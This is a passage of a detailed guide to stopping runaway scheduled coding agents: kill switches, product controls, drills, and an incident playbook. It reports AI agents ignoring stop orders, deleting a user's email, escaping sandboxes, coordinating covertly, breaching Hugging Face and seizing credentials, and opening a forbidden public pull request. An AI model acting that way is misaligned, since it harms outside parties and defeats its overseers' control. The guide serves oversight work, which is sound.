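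The evidence for this account is Yue's own posts and screenshots, and reports differ on the damage. Goldman wrote that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails. One screenshot shows a command targeting mail from before 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep, so "entire inbox" may be an exaggeration.

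Compaction explains why the agent started deleting without approval, but not why it continued after three orders to stop. The program may have held Yue's messages until the agent finished what it was doing, or the model may have received them and carried on. The screenshot doesn't show which. Either way, messages sent through the agent's own conversation didn't stop it, but ending its processes did.

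In tests, some AI models have also worked against being shut down. Agents usually follow stop commands, so TechTarget overstates the problem when it claims that an agent with the option to ignore one will do so. But people mostly need the switch when an agent is malfunctioning, which is when it is least likely to handle a message properly.

The agent also shouldn't be able to change the switch. If Dana removes a timer and the nightly agent can edit the timers on its machine, it might mistake the missing timer for a fault and restore it. The setting should be somewhere the agent's keys don't give it access.

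But Dana must be able to reach the switch easily. Yue had a control outside the agent, but she had to be at the computer to use it. A switch for an agent that runs at night should work from a phone.

### Pausing a run or ending it

Pausing an agent keeps its conversation and files so that it can continue later. Google's *Running Tasks with Jules* says that a paused Jules task does no work until the user unpauses it or gives it another prompt. A pause is often enough to deal with duplicate submissions, and it does little harm if the alarm is false.

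A paused run keeps its access, so anything that can resume it can also let it write again. Its information also goes out of date. Suppose Dana pauses the agent halfway through a fix and resumes it two days later, after somebody else has fixed the bug. Unless the submitter checks the lease and the project's current code, the agent may submit a duplicate fix. It is safer to keep the paused run as evidence and start a new one.

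Terminating a run avoids the risk that a paused run will resume, but it can destroy evidence. If the transcript and partial fix exist only on a temporary machine, they disappear with it. Google's *Managing tasks and repos* warns that deleted Jules tasks are gone permanently. GitHub lets users archive a Copilot cloud session but not delete it.

Archiving a session can make the run history misleading. If somebody archives the session of a successful scheduled task in Claude Code, Anthropic's run history changes the run's label from succeeded to cancelled. If Dana archived 12 successful sessions after a flood, the history would show them all as cancelled. Dana should copy the run history before changing anything.

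Termination can also leave a write half finished. Opening one pull request takes several steps, and a stop can fall between any two of them:

| Last step completed | What remains | What could happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Agent wrote the fix | A lease on the bug | Other runs skip the bug until the lease expires |
| Submitter pushed the branch | A branch without a pull request | The leftover branch blocks the fix, or a new run pushes a second branch |
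| Submitter opened the pull request | A pull request missing from the run record | The next run submits a duplicate |
| Submitter saved the result | A complete record | Nothing goes wrong |

The second-to-last row is the worst for a maintainer because an emergency stop would cause the problem it was meant to end. When the agent restarts, the submitter should compare its records with the project's actual branches and pull requests before it accepts new work.

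MuleSoft, a Salesforce company that sells software for connecting business systems, distinguishes a soft stop, which lets work in progress finish, from a hard stop, which cuts traffic at once. An operator can use a hard stop for the agent and a soft stop for the submitter. Ending the agent immediately does little harm if it can't write to the project itself. The submitter can take a few more seconds to finish the write it has started, then refuse everything else.

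If that write is dangerous, such as a pull request containing malicious code, the submitter should also stop at once, even if that leaves a stray branch for Dana to clean up later.

### Stop controls in current products

GitHub, Anthropic and Google all document ways to stop scheduled coding agents, but the controls differ:

| | GitHub Copilot | Claude Code | Jules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current run | Stop the session; commits already pushed remain | Archive the run's session | Pause or delete the task |
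| Future runs | Disable or delete the automation | Switch the scheduled task off or delete it | Delete the scheduled task |
| Wider stop | A repository administrator can disable automations there | An organisation's owner can switch off scheduled tasks for everyone | None in the guide to scheduled tasks |

GitHub calls a saved Copilot task with a trigger an automation. GitHub's *Creating automations with Copilot cloud agent* lists the controls for disabling and re-enabling one. Only the automation's creator can use these controls, because other people can't see the automation, even if they administer the repository, according to GitHub's *About Copilot automations*. They can see the sessions it starts.

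Suppose Dana creates an automation and goes on holiday. A colleague could see a new session appear every night but be unable to find what starts it. An administrator could disable automations for the whole repository or block the Copilot cloud agent there, but either step would also stop everyone else's work with the agent.

Claude Code has a similar gap. A scheduled task belongs to one person's account and isn't shared with teammates. The organisation's owner can stop everyone's tasks with one setting, but a way for a colleague to stop just one agent would also be useful. Until then, a team could run its agents from a shared account that at least two people can open.

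Operators should test Claude Code's controls before relying on them in an emergency. Anthropic describes the on/off switch as pausing the schedule, but also writes that paused tasks don't run, which should include tasks started by other programs. Deleting the token those programs use to start tasks makes sure of this and takes effect immediately. Operators should also check how quickly archiving a session interrupts work in progress.

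Google's *Scheduled Tasks* lists deletion as the only way to stop a recurring Jules task. The Jules user whose task started 12 times in one night would have had to delete it, then create it again once Google fixed the fault. It would help to copy the prompt before deleting the task.

Closing a window does not reliably stop any of these agents. Copilot's cloud sessions and Claude Code's cloud tasks continue when the user shuts the laptop. Claude Code can also run a repeating loop in a background session on the user's own machine. Anthropic warns that detaching from that session leaves the loop running, so the user has to press Esc before detaching to stop it.

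#### MuleSoft's four scopes

MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch is a separate product that works across agents from different makers. MuleSoft describes four scopes for a stop:

- *Request* stops one call that has gone wrong.
- *Session* stops one conversation or run.
- *Agent* stops one agent everywhere.
- *Tenant* stops everything in a customer's account.

For a flood of duplicates, the agent is usually the right scope for the switch. If the switch stops only a request or session, the nightly timer can start another, and stopping the tenant would also shut down unrelated agents.

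The product stops an agent by blocking its access to model proxies, the gateways it uses to reach an AI model. Without a model, the agent can't choose its next step. But if the program around the model already has a finished fix and its own GitHub key, it might still submit the fix. The code that submits fixes therefore needs a separate switch.

MuleSoft's quarantine blocks an agent only at the model proxies that have the kill-switch policy, according to the setup instructions in *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*. An administrator has to apply the policy to each proxy separately, so an agent could keep working through one that somebody forgot to configure. In its announcement, MuleSoft makes the broader claim that a quarantine blocks the agent at every model proxy. The feature also requires a self-managed gateway.

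The same instructions explain how to quarantine and restore an agent, but not how to stop a single request, session or tenant. A person has to review the flagged agent and confirm the quarantine. MuleSoft also provides a field for blocking agents by identifier. The identifier must match exactly, so one mistyped character would leave the agent running.

MuleSoft says that restoring an agent returns it to exactly the state it was in before the stop, without manual data repair. That may be true of the agent's connection to its model, but it can't be true of an outside project that has changed in the meantime or a pull request whose result the agent never received.

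#### How many agents have a documented stop

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others can run without supervision but had no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment.

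The index covers public documents up to the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the controls, so those on some of the 20 agents may not work well, and some of the other ten agents may have controls that their makers hadn't described. Companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The index is therefore better evidence of what a buyer could find out in advance than of how many agents a person can stop. It also leaves out agents that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot, though it includes Claude Code.

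### How much gets through before the stop

The number of further submissions depends on how fast the agents submit and how long it takes to stop them:

*further submissions = rate × (time to notice + time to stop) + submissions in flight*

Submissions in flight are those that have already left the operator's control, or that a soft stop allows to finish.

An agent that has opened 12 pull requests in three hours is averaging four an hour. If noticing and stopping it takes another 30 minutes, it will open about two more. This is a nuisance, but Dana has time to find the right page and read the instructions.

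Twenty agents that each submit a pull request every two minutes produce ten a minute, or 300 in the same 30 minutes. If a soft stop then allows each agent to finish one more, the total is 320. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take 80 hours.

Noticing a problem usually takes longer than stopping the agent. If a timer misfires at 2:30 and nobody looks until 7:30, cutting the time to press the switch from one minute to ten seconds makes almost no difference. An alert that wakes somebody, or an automatic pause, would help much more. Stopping quickly matters more with the 20 fast agents, because they open another 100 pull requests in the ten minutes someone spends looking for a forgotten password.

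The time responders take to decide also matters. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI began requiring responders to pause activity unless they can identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios. That limit keeps an investigation from delaying the pause indefinitely, but it would be too long for a flood from 20 fast agents, which could send 300 pull requests before the deadline.

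The formula assumes a steady rate. When agents start other agents, the same delay lets through more pull requests the longer the chain has been running. Suppose every run opens one pull request and starts three more runs, with each round taking 20 minutes. Stopping the chain after three rounds leaves 13 pull requests (1 + 3 + 9). Stopping it an hour later adds another 351 (27 + 81 + 243).

Trading firms have had to solve this problem at much higher speeds. On 1 August 2012, the American firm Knight Capital had new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers, and a signal meant for that software activated disused code on the eighth. In about 45 minutes, the firm sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212, and it lost over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that staff had worsened the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers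 that had it, which caused the disused code to activate there too. EU rules for algorithmic trading, in Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, require firms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. Firms need to cancel existing orders as well as block new ones, because an order already in the market can still lead to a trade. Similarly, a maintainer can merge a bad pull request after its agent has stopped, so the switch should also list the agent's open submissions and let the operator withdraw them together.

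### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will require a stop control for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under the text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must enable the people who oversee such a system, as appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

Those people must also be able to monitor the system for faults and to disregard, override or reverse its output. The Act doesn't prescribe a particular kind of switch. The reference to a safe state suggests that ending a program halfway through a write may not always be enough.

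Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the start date as 2 December 2027 for systems used in the sensitive areas listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

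Most coding agents will fall outside Article 14 even then. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that the classification depends on the purpose the provider specifies. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the eight areas in Annex III, which include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. Finding bugs in a date form isn't among them. An agent sold for ranking job applicants could be high-risk, even if it uses the same model as an agent that finds bugs.

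The operator of a nightly coding agent will therefore usually need a switch for practical reasons and not because Article 14 demands one.

### Testing the switch

An untested switch may fail because a password has expired or because everyone forgot about a second timer. MuleSoft advises operators to practise stopping and restoring an agent that isn't doing real work. TechTarget recommends regular drills that measure response time and check that the agent's credentials no longer work.

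Dana could test the nightly agent in a practice repository:

1. Set up a copy of the agent with its own account and keys. Plant some bugs and have the timer start a run every ten minutes.
2. Wait until one run is in progress, another is queued and a child agent has started. Delay the reply to one request so that its result is unknown.
3. Ask somebody who didn't build the switch to stop the agent from a phone, using only the written instructions. Start timing when you ask.
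4. Record every branch, pull request, issue and comment that appears after that person presses the switch.
5. Try to write to the repository with the agent's old tokens.
6. Leave the agent off until every old token would have expired and at least two scheduled starts have passed.
7. Check that the logs survived and that unrelated agents kept running.
8. Restore the agent and check that it doesn't run all the missed tasks at once or resubmit work from before the stop.

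A reasonable standard for passing the test is that the person presses the switch within five minutes of being asked and nothing new reaches the repository more than one minute after the switch is pressed. The old tokens must fail, and the logs must account for every request. A submission may arrive after that minute only if it was sent before the switch was pressed and the switch listed it as having no known result.

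Five minutes may be too long for faster agents. If a project can tolerate 20 unwanted pull requests and the agents can send four a minute, the operator has five minutes to both notice the problem and stop them. An operator who can't meet that target should lower the agents' rate limit.

One successful test is weak evidence that the switch works. A switch that randomly fails one time in ten still has a 73% chance of passing three tests in a row, and the chance of an unbroken run of passes doesn't fall below 5% until the 29th test. That is too many drills to run by hand, but a program can press the switch at random moments in the practice repository every night, including after the agent pushes a branch and before it opens the pull request. A person should repeat the full drill every few months and whenever the agent gets a new key, trigger or host.

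## The incident playbook, from first alert to restart

Pressing the kill switch stops the flood, but it leaves a pile of open pull requests, and the fault will come back if someone simply turns the agent on again. A playbook sets out the steps, roles and decision rules for dealing with both problems. Writing it in advance helps because the person who gets an alert at night may not have built the agent.

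In the table, the responder is whoever takes the alert. In a small team, that may also be the agent's owner. The time targets are measured from the first alert. They are suggestions for an agent that sends a few pull requests an hour, and a faster agent needs to be stopped sooner.

| Step | Who | Target | Usual mistake | Sign of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the flood | Responder | 5 minutes | Reviewing the code before deciding | New submissions arrive while you read |
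| 2. Stop it | Responder, without asking permission | 10 minutes | Cancelling one run or blocking only pull requests | Another run starts, or issues appear instead |
| 3. Save the records | Responder | 20 minutes | Deleting or restarting things first | A pull request names a run that has no transcript |
| 4. Find everything the agent created | Responder, then owner | 45 minutes for a first list | Searching one account or one project | Somebody else complains |
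| 5. Tell the project | Responder or owner, but only one of them | 1 hour | Waiting until you know the cause | Maintainers are still reviewing duplicates |
| 6. Clean up | Owner, once the maintainer agrees | Same day | Commenting on every duplicate | People complain about notifications |
| 7. Find the cause | Owner | 1 week | Blaming the model | The only fix is a new line in the prompt |
| 8. Restart | Owner, after a second person checks | No deadline | Restarting because things have gone quiet | A second fix for the same bug arrives |

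Blocking only pull requests is an easy mistake to make with GitHub Agentic Workflows, because its default fallback lets the flood continue as issues.

### Confirming the flood

In five minutes, the responder can compare the number of runs with the number scheduled and check whether the two newest pull requests fix the same bug. They can look for the cause later. If they still can't tell after five minutes whether the agent is flooding the project, they should stop it and keep investigating.

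The first alert may come from a stranger. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61 revision 3), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) recommend giving outsiders a way to report incidents and taking their reports seriously. One of their examples is a call from someone who says the organisation's system is attacking theirs. A maintainer's complaint about an agent is similar, and should go to the person on call instead of a general inbox.

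The responder should write down what they saw even if they decide that nothing is wrong, because the next responder may need it.

### How OpenAI decided whether to stop

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The July responders' leaders did not know how significant this was |
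| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity took an internal service down, and monitoring raised another alert | Responders took the service offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | | Hacking tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face | Nothing, because OpenAI had not noticed |
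| 19 July | Monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC | Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Responders found evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face's breach | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the test from running |

OpenAI doesn't explain the advice of 27 June. Responders had traced the scanning to a hacking test, which is supposed to produce hacking activity, so they may have considered it normal. But responders can know which agents set off an alert without knowing whether anyone approved what those agents were doing. An operator could make the same mistake by dismissing forty pull requests because they came from the bug-finding agent.

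OpenAI responded much more firmly on 5 July, but it resumed the tests two days later, after fixing the weakness it had found. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again by another route. If OpenAI had stopped the test on 27 June and restarted it just as quickly, the result might have been the same, so restarting early seems at least as serious an error as failing to stop the test on 27 June.

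People at OpenAI already had information that could have justified a longer pause. A team had seen the message board in May, and the June responders had linked it to the scanning. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of the July response didn't know the board existed or recognize the significance of the agents' communication. Rebuilding the service then erased the board as a side effect. A single incident log that every responder reads first would have been a simple way to pass the information on.

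On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the tests. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for the company's monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

#### The 30-minute rule

Under OpenAI's new rule, responders should pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The 30 minutes start when they receive the page. The monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity being discovered, so an hour may pass before the pause. The most severe alerts page people at any hour. In August, OpenAI was still building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

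The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, but its effect depends on what counts as a false alert. The 27 June alert was accurate because agents were scanning the network. The rule would have required a pause that day if an alert is false only when the activity didn't happen, but the same staff could have let the test continue if an alert is also false when the activity looks harmless. A playbook should therefore count an alert as false only if the activity didn't happen or a named person had approved it beforehand.

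OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch the next incident early, because OpenAI improved it using what it learned from this one.

#### Who may stop an agent and who may restart it

OpenAI also plans to define which agent behaviours require escalation and who can make the main decisions, including whether to pause or end activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. Its report lists these decisions but not who will make them.

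For a small operator, a reasonable rule is that anyone on call may stop any agent, but only the owner may restart it, after a second person has checked the conditions. Restarting needs more checks because a mistaken restart can repeat the whole incident, while stopping a healthy agent by mistake usually loses a night's work.

The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group that develops security guidance, includes a sample table of roles. In it, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer does it, and legal staff are consulted. That may suit a model that serves customers, but with a bug-finding agent at three in the morning, waiting for a lawyer would probably do more harm than stopping the agent by mistake. The framework tells organisations to adapt the table.

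### Weighing a false alarm against a flood

Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real, *F* the cost of stopping a healthy agent, and *H* the extra harm a real flood does while people wait. Stopping at once has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and waiting has an expected cost of *pH*. Stopping is cheaper when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *H*).

Suppose that a false alarm costs half an hour of somebody's time for each agent stopped, and that each unwanted pull request takes 15 minutes to review:

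| Situation | Harm from waiting | Cost of a false alarm | Stop if the chance of a real flood is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent sends 4 an hour; wait 30 minutes | 2 pull requests, half an hour | Half an hour | 50% |
| One agent sends 4 an hour; wait 6 hours | 24 pull requests, 6 hours | Half an hour | 8% |
| Twenty agents send 10 a minute; wait 30 minutes | 300 pull requests, 75 hours | 10 hours | 12% |

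Someone at their desk who thinks the alert is probably false can reasonably spend half an hour investigating the slow agent. But going back to sleep until morning is a bad choice, even if nine in ten such alerts are false.

A false alarm wastes the operator's time, but most of the harm from a flood falls on the maintainer. An operator who counts only their own time would set *H* close to zero and almost never stop the agents. OpenAI faced a similar imbalance in June, when stopping the test would have delayed its own work while much of the risk fell on outsiders.

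OpenAI did eventually accept a much longer stop. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company had paused training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI was responding both to the breach and to its concerns about the hacking abilities of its next model, Astra.

Repeated false alarms may lead people to dismiss alerts without looking, which the formula leaves out. Making each stop less disruptive helps more than raising the threshold. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that pauses one session and alerts its user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt less.

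Stopping less of the system also reduces the disruption from a false alarm. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) warns that organisations that can't see what their AI is doing tend to shut down too much, and recommends stopping the smallest part that contains the problem. If Dana can't tell which of her twenty agents is sending the pull requests, she has to stop all twenty.

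### Saving the records

It is better to have the submitter refuse new writes before anyone copies evidence, because refusing them destroys nothing. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies before containing an incident, but taken literally, that would let a flood continue during the copying. Once the submitter is refusing writes, the responder can copy the files of any runs still in progress and then cancel those runs. If the platform deletes a run's files when the run ends, the stop command should copy them automatically just before it cancels anything.

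The responder should save:

- the run records and transcripts
- the scheduler's history and the submitter's queue
- the exact instructions and settings the agent was using
- the project's list of pull requests, as it looked before anyone tidied it
- a note of each thing the responder did, and when

Without that last item, nobody may be able to tell three days later whether the agent or the responder deleted a branch.

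Records matter more for an agent than for an ordinary program, because running the agent again may not produce the same behaviour. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises investigators to reconstruct events from logs rather than rely on re-running the system.

Files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service helped OpenAI find out whom its agents had harmed. Responders preserved the files before removing them from the account. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials in the files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. This strongly suggested that both companies were investigating the same incident.

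### Finding everything the agent created

The search should cover every project the agent could reach, and it should look for more than pull requests:

- branches, issues and comments
- timers and other triggers, including any the agent set up itself
- keys, tokens and accounts
- child agents and whatever they created
- work by other people that uses the agent's submissions

It helps to list the agent's pull requests twice, once from the submitter's log and once by searching the platform for the agent's account and its hidden label. If a pull request appears only on the platform, a reply may have got lost or the agent may have had another way to write. If it appears only in the log, the submission may have failed or somebody may have deleted the pull request.

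Early on 20 July, OpenAI's responders ended six groups of running programs that its agents had created. They also disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. Stopping the tests alone would have left those accounts in place. On 19 July, agents running on a different model had found key material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access.

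A search for unusual activity can miss a copy of an agent that handles little traffic, so the operator should also go through the full list of what is installed and running. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of models behind most of the breach. Six days later, OpenAI found and shut down one more version, which had been handling little traffic.

The nightly bug-fixing agent is more likely to leave a stray branch or a second timer, but the operator should check for keys and accounts too.

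Closing a pull request doesn't undo the influence it has already had. During a test in 2026, an internal OpenAI model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The user had told the model to post results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions called for a pull request, and the model opened one on the public repository. OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record submissions cited it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing.

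The method in that pull request was an improvement, so spreading it did little harm, but a bad fix can spread in the same way. The operator should therefore search for links to the agent's pull requests and check whether anyone has merged or copied the code.

### Telling the receiving project

The first message should say what the agent did, when it stopped, whether maintainers need to do anything, and whom to contact. It doesn't need to give the cause. It should come from a person's account, partly because the project may have blocked the agent's account. If the agent reached several projects, each should get one message. Anything that might expose a security flaw should go to the project's private security contact.

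It also helps to ask the project's maintainers what they have seen, because the people receiving an agent's work may have evidence that its operator lacks. Hugging Face disclosed its breach on 16 July. OpenAI wrote the next day, but as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data. When the companies spoke again on 20 July, Hugging Face reported that its investigation had turned up the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

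### Cleaning up without a second flood

Suppose the agent has opened 36 pull requests for three bugs, and ten people receive notifications about everything in the project. If the operator closes the 33 duplicates with an apology on each, those people could get 330 notifications in total, compared with ten from a single notice that lists all 33.

| Method | Best for | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Close in bulk, with one notice | Near-identical pull requests that nobody has discussed | Somebody who finds one later may not know why it closed |
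| Close one by one, with a reason on each | Pull requests that people have reviewed or built on | Each comment can notify everyone watching |
| Leave the closing to the maintainer | Projects that prefer their own process | It takes the maintainer's time |

In most floods, the operator can close untouched duplicates without comment, perhaps with a label that identifies the incident, and explain a closure only where someone has joined the discussion. The operator should first ask the maintainer, who may already be reviewing one of the copies.

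That copy is usually the one to keep. For the other bugs, the operator can discard fixes that fail the tests, then prefer a small change that includes its own test. Reading all 36 pull requests at 15 minutes each would take nine hours. Reading only the three most promising fixes for each bug would take the operator two and a quarter hours, and the maintainer would then need only 45 minutes to review the three chosen fixes. If none of the fixes for a bug is any good, the operator can close them all and open one issue that describes the bug.

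The operator should record the closed copies as "duplicate". If the operator records them as "rejected", the agent's duplicate check may block every future fix for those bugs, including a new version of the fix the operator kept, if a maintainer asks for one.

A short script that closes a list of pull requests a person has checked is safer than having an agent clean up. GitHub's system lists a limit of ten pull requests that an agent can close in one run, so closing 33 would take four runs. Using the agent that caused the flood would also mean turning it back on before anyone knows what went wrong.

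### Finding the cause

The owner needs to know why the flood started and why it lasted as long as it did, because the causes often differ. For example, a faulty timer may have started the flood, but it may have lasted five hours because the alert went to somebody on holiday.

If the owner can reproduce the fault in a practice repository, the explanation is probably right. This test works well for timer faults, retry faults and missing checks, which don't depend much on what the model writes. If the only proposed fix is an instruction such as "do not open duplicates", the owner has probably not found the cause.

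An explanation can also be too narrow. On 5 July, OpenAI correctly identified a weakness and fixed it, but the agents kept looking for other ways out. For the nightly agent, a narrow explanation would be that Tuesday's timer sent two start signals. A more useful explanation is that nothing stops two runs from working on the same bug.

The Coalition for Secure AI suggests holding a review within one to two weeks of resolving an incident. Nelson and colleagues recommend sharing many lessons as soon as somebody learns them. A team can do both. If the scheduler is faulty, owners of other agents that use it need to know the same day, but a discussion of why the alert went to the wrong person can wait a week.

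### Conditions for restarting

Before the agent goes back to normal work, it should meet four conditions:

1. The owner has fixed the cause and tested the fix by recreating the fault.
2. The agent has completed a trial run that writes nothing to the project.
3. The first live runs have a low cap, such as one pull request each.
4. A named person is watching those runs and can stop them.

For the trial run, GitHub's *Staged Mode* describes a setting that lets an agent do all its work but replaces each write with a preview. For a pull request, the preview shows the title, description, branch and code changes. GitHub suggests running the agent on a real event, reading the preview and adjusting the instructions until the output looks right.

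A staged run can still write to the project in two ways. First, operators can set staging for each type of output, which overrides the general setting, so an agent might preview its pull requests but post real comments. Second, custom jobs receive a signal that staged mode is on, but they skip their writes only if their code checks for it. Somebody should check the project after the trial to confirm that nothing changed.

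Staged runs can also make a working duplicate check look broken. The first trial opens no pull requests, so the second may find the same bugs and propose the same fixes. To test the check, the owner can leave a pull request with a real fix open in the project and see whether the trial proposes that fix again.

As with tests of the switch, one clean trial can easily miss an occasional fault. Recreating the fault on purpose is more informative than waiting for more nights without an incident.

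The first live run is best held during working hours, even if the agent normally works at night. The owner can raise the cap after perhaps five clean runs.

OpenAI followed a similar sequence with the internal model that opened the unwanted pull request. It paused access, built tests from the failures it had seen, and replayed a small set of past situations with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. The company then restored limited access.

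That judgement is open to question. One of the missed actions was a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to end on its machine. The command timed out before it ran, so it did no damage. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model doesn't always behave the same way in a replay, so a clean replay may partly be luck.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI approved the restart of each piece of work separately and did not automatically clear even its lower-risk hacking tests. An operator with several agents can do the same by restarting one and leaving the rest off until the first has behaved normally for a few days.

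### What published guidance says when there is no attacker

Most incident guides come from computer security, where there is usually an attacker. They differ on whether a flood from the nightly agent, which has no attacker behind it, counts as an incident.

| Guidance | Does the flood count? | Most useful part | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Yes | Clear triggers, backup contacts and a copy stored elsewhere | Its example triggers would miss the flood |
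| NIST | Arguably | Authority to shut things down, and attention to outside reports | It leaves out detailed steps |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Yes | Roles, evidence and disabling an agent's tools | Its six sample playbooks all concern attacks |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Yes, if the behaviour goes beyond what people will tolerate | Stopping the smallest part | It offers concepts more than procedures |
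| Meghnagi and colleagues | No | Settling ownership in advance, and containing in stages | It defines incidents by the kind of attack |

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* fits best. It applies when agents fail completely or "behave unexpectedly", whatever the reason. It mainly covers how people can do the agent's work by hand until it recovers, which matters little for an agent that looks for bugs. One of its example triggers is an error rate above 50% for 15 minutes. An agent that successfully opens 36 pull requests has an error rate of zero, so the operator would need a trigger based on the number of submissions.

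All seven examples of incidents in Nelson and colleagues' NIST guide describe something an attacker does. But the guide's definition of an incident also includes violations of acceptable-use policies, and a flood might violate the hosting platform's policy or the operator's own. The guide leaves out detailed steps because they change too often and vary too much between organisations. It does recommend that policies name who may disconnect or shut down equipment, which would help with any runaway agent.

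The Coalition for Secure AI lists "Rogue Agentic AI" as a type of incident and defines it as an agent taking unexpected actions, such as closing a curtain when somebody says "thanks". That definition clearly includes accidents, but the sample playbooks deal with attacks such as poisoned data, malicious prompts and stolen cloud credentials. The advice to disable an agent's tools is still useful, since a bug-finding agent that can't submit can't add to the queue.

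The Japanese institute argues that NIST's guide doesn't adequately cover AI systems whose behaviour changes as they run. The institute's own definition of an incident doesn't require an attacker, but its main agent scenario begins with an attacker hiding a malicious instruction in a report, which causes an agent to order an unauthorised shipment.

A small operator could sensibly take the layout from AWS and the rules on authority from NIST, then write the steps for duplicates separately.

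### Rehearsing the playbook

A drill of the whole playbook tests whether people know what to do as well as whether the switch works. AWS recommends talking through the steps every quarter and carrying them out in a practice environment twice a year. For one agent that works on one project, two half-hour drills a year are probably enough.

In a good drill, a colleague plays a maintainer and sends a complaint while the agent's owner is away. Somebody records how long it takes to stop the agent and send the first message. The practice repository should contain a dozen planted duplicates, including one that the "maintainer" has started reviewing, to test whether the responder keeps the right copy. Some drills should be false alarms, so people learn they won't get into trouble for stopping a healthy agent.

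AWS warns against keeping emergency instructions in a system that depends on the one that has failed. If the playbook is in a private repository and the responder has suspended the account that can open it, nobody can read the next step. The responder should have a copy on their phone.

### The nightly agent goes wrong at two in the morning

In this example, the nightly agent can open three pull requests per run but doesn't check for fixes that are already open. The seventh submission of the day alerts Lee, who is on call, but doesn't pause anything. Times are in UTC.

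| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | The timer starts a run, receives no confirmation, and starts another run every ten minutes. |
| 02:20–02:40 | Three runs finish. Each opens pull requests for the same three bugs. |
| 02:40 | The seventh submission sends an alert to Lee's phone. |
| 02:43 | Lee opens the saved copy of the playbook. |
| 02:46 | The status table shows one scheduled run and five actual runs. The two newest pull requests fix bugs that already have fixes. |
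| 02:48 | Lee presses the switch. The submitter refuses new writes, and the timer stops. |
| 02:50 | The stop command copies the files of the two unfinished runs, then cancels them. |
| 02:58 | Lee finishes saving the transcripts, settings and scheduler history. |
| 03:05 | The log shows nine pull requests, but the project has ten. A reply at 02:47 got lost. Lee also finds three issues from a review agent that the pull requests set off. |
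| 03:15 | Lee posts one notice to the project. |
| 03:20 | Lee checks that nothing new has arrived since 02:48, then goes back to bed. |
| 08:30 | Dana reads Lee's notes and takes over. |
| 09:10 | The maintainer agrees to the clean-up and mentions having started to review one of the copies. |
| 09:50 | Dana keeps that copy and the best fix for each of the other two bugs. She closes seven pull requests and three issues without comments, and updates the notice. |
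| 11:30 | Dana finds that an update made the agent slow to confirm that it had started, so the scheduler kept trying. She changes the scheduler to claim each start time once, and adds a check for open fixes. |
| 14:00 | In the practice repository, Dana delays the confirmation on purpose. Only one run starts. |
| 15:00 | A staged run finds the three open fixes, proposes none of them again, and previews a fix for a fourth bug. |
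| Next day, 14:00 | After Lee checks the restart conditions, the agent runs live with a cap of one while Dana watches. |
| A week later | After five clean runs, Dana raises the cap to three. The team discusses why the alert didn't also pause the agent. |

Lee's notice reads:

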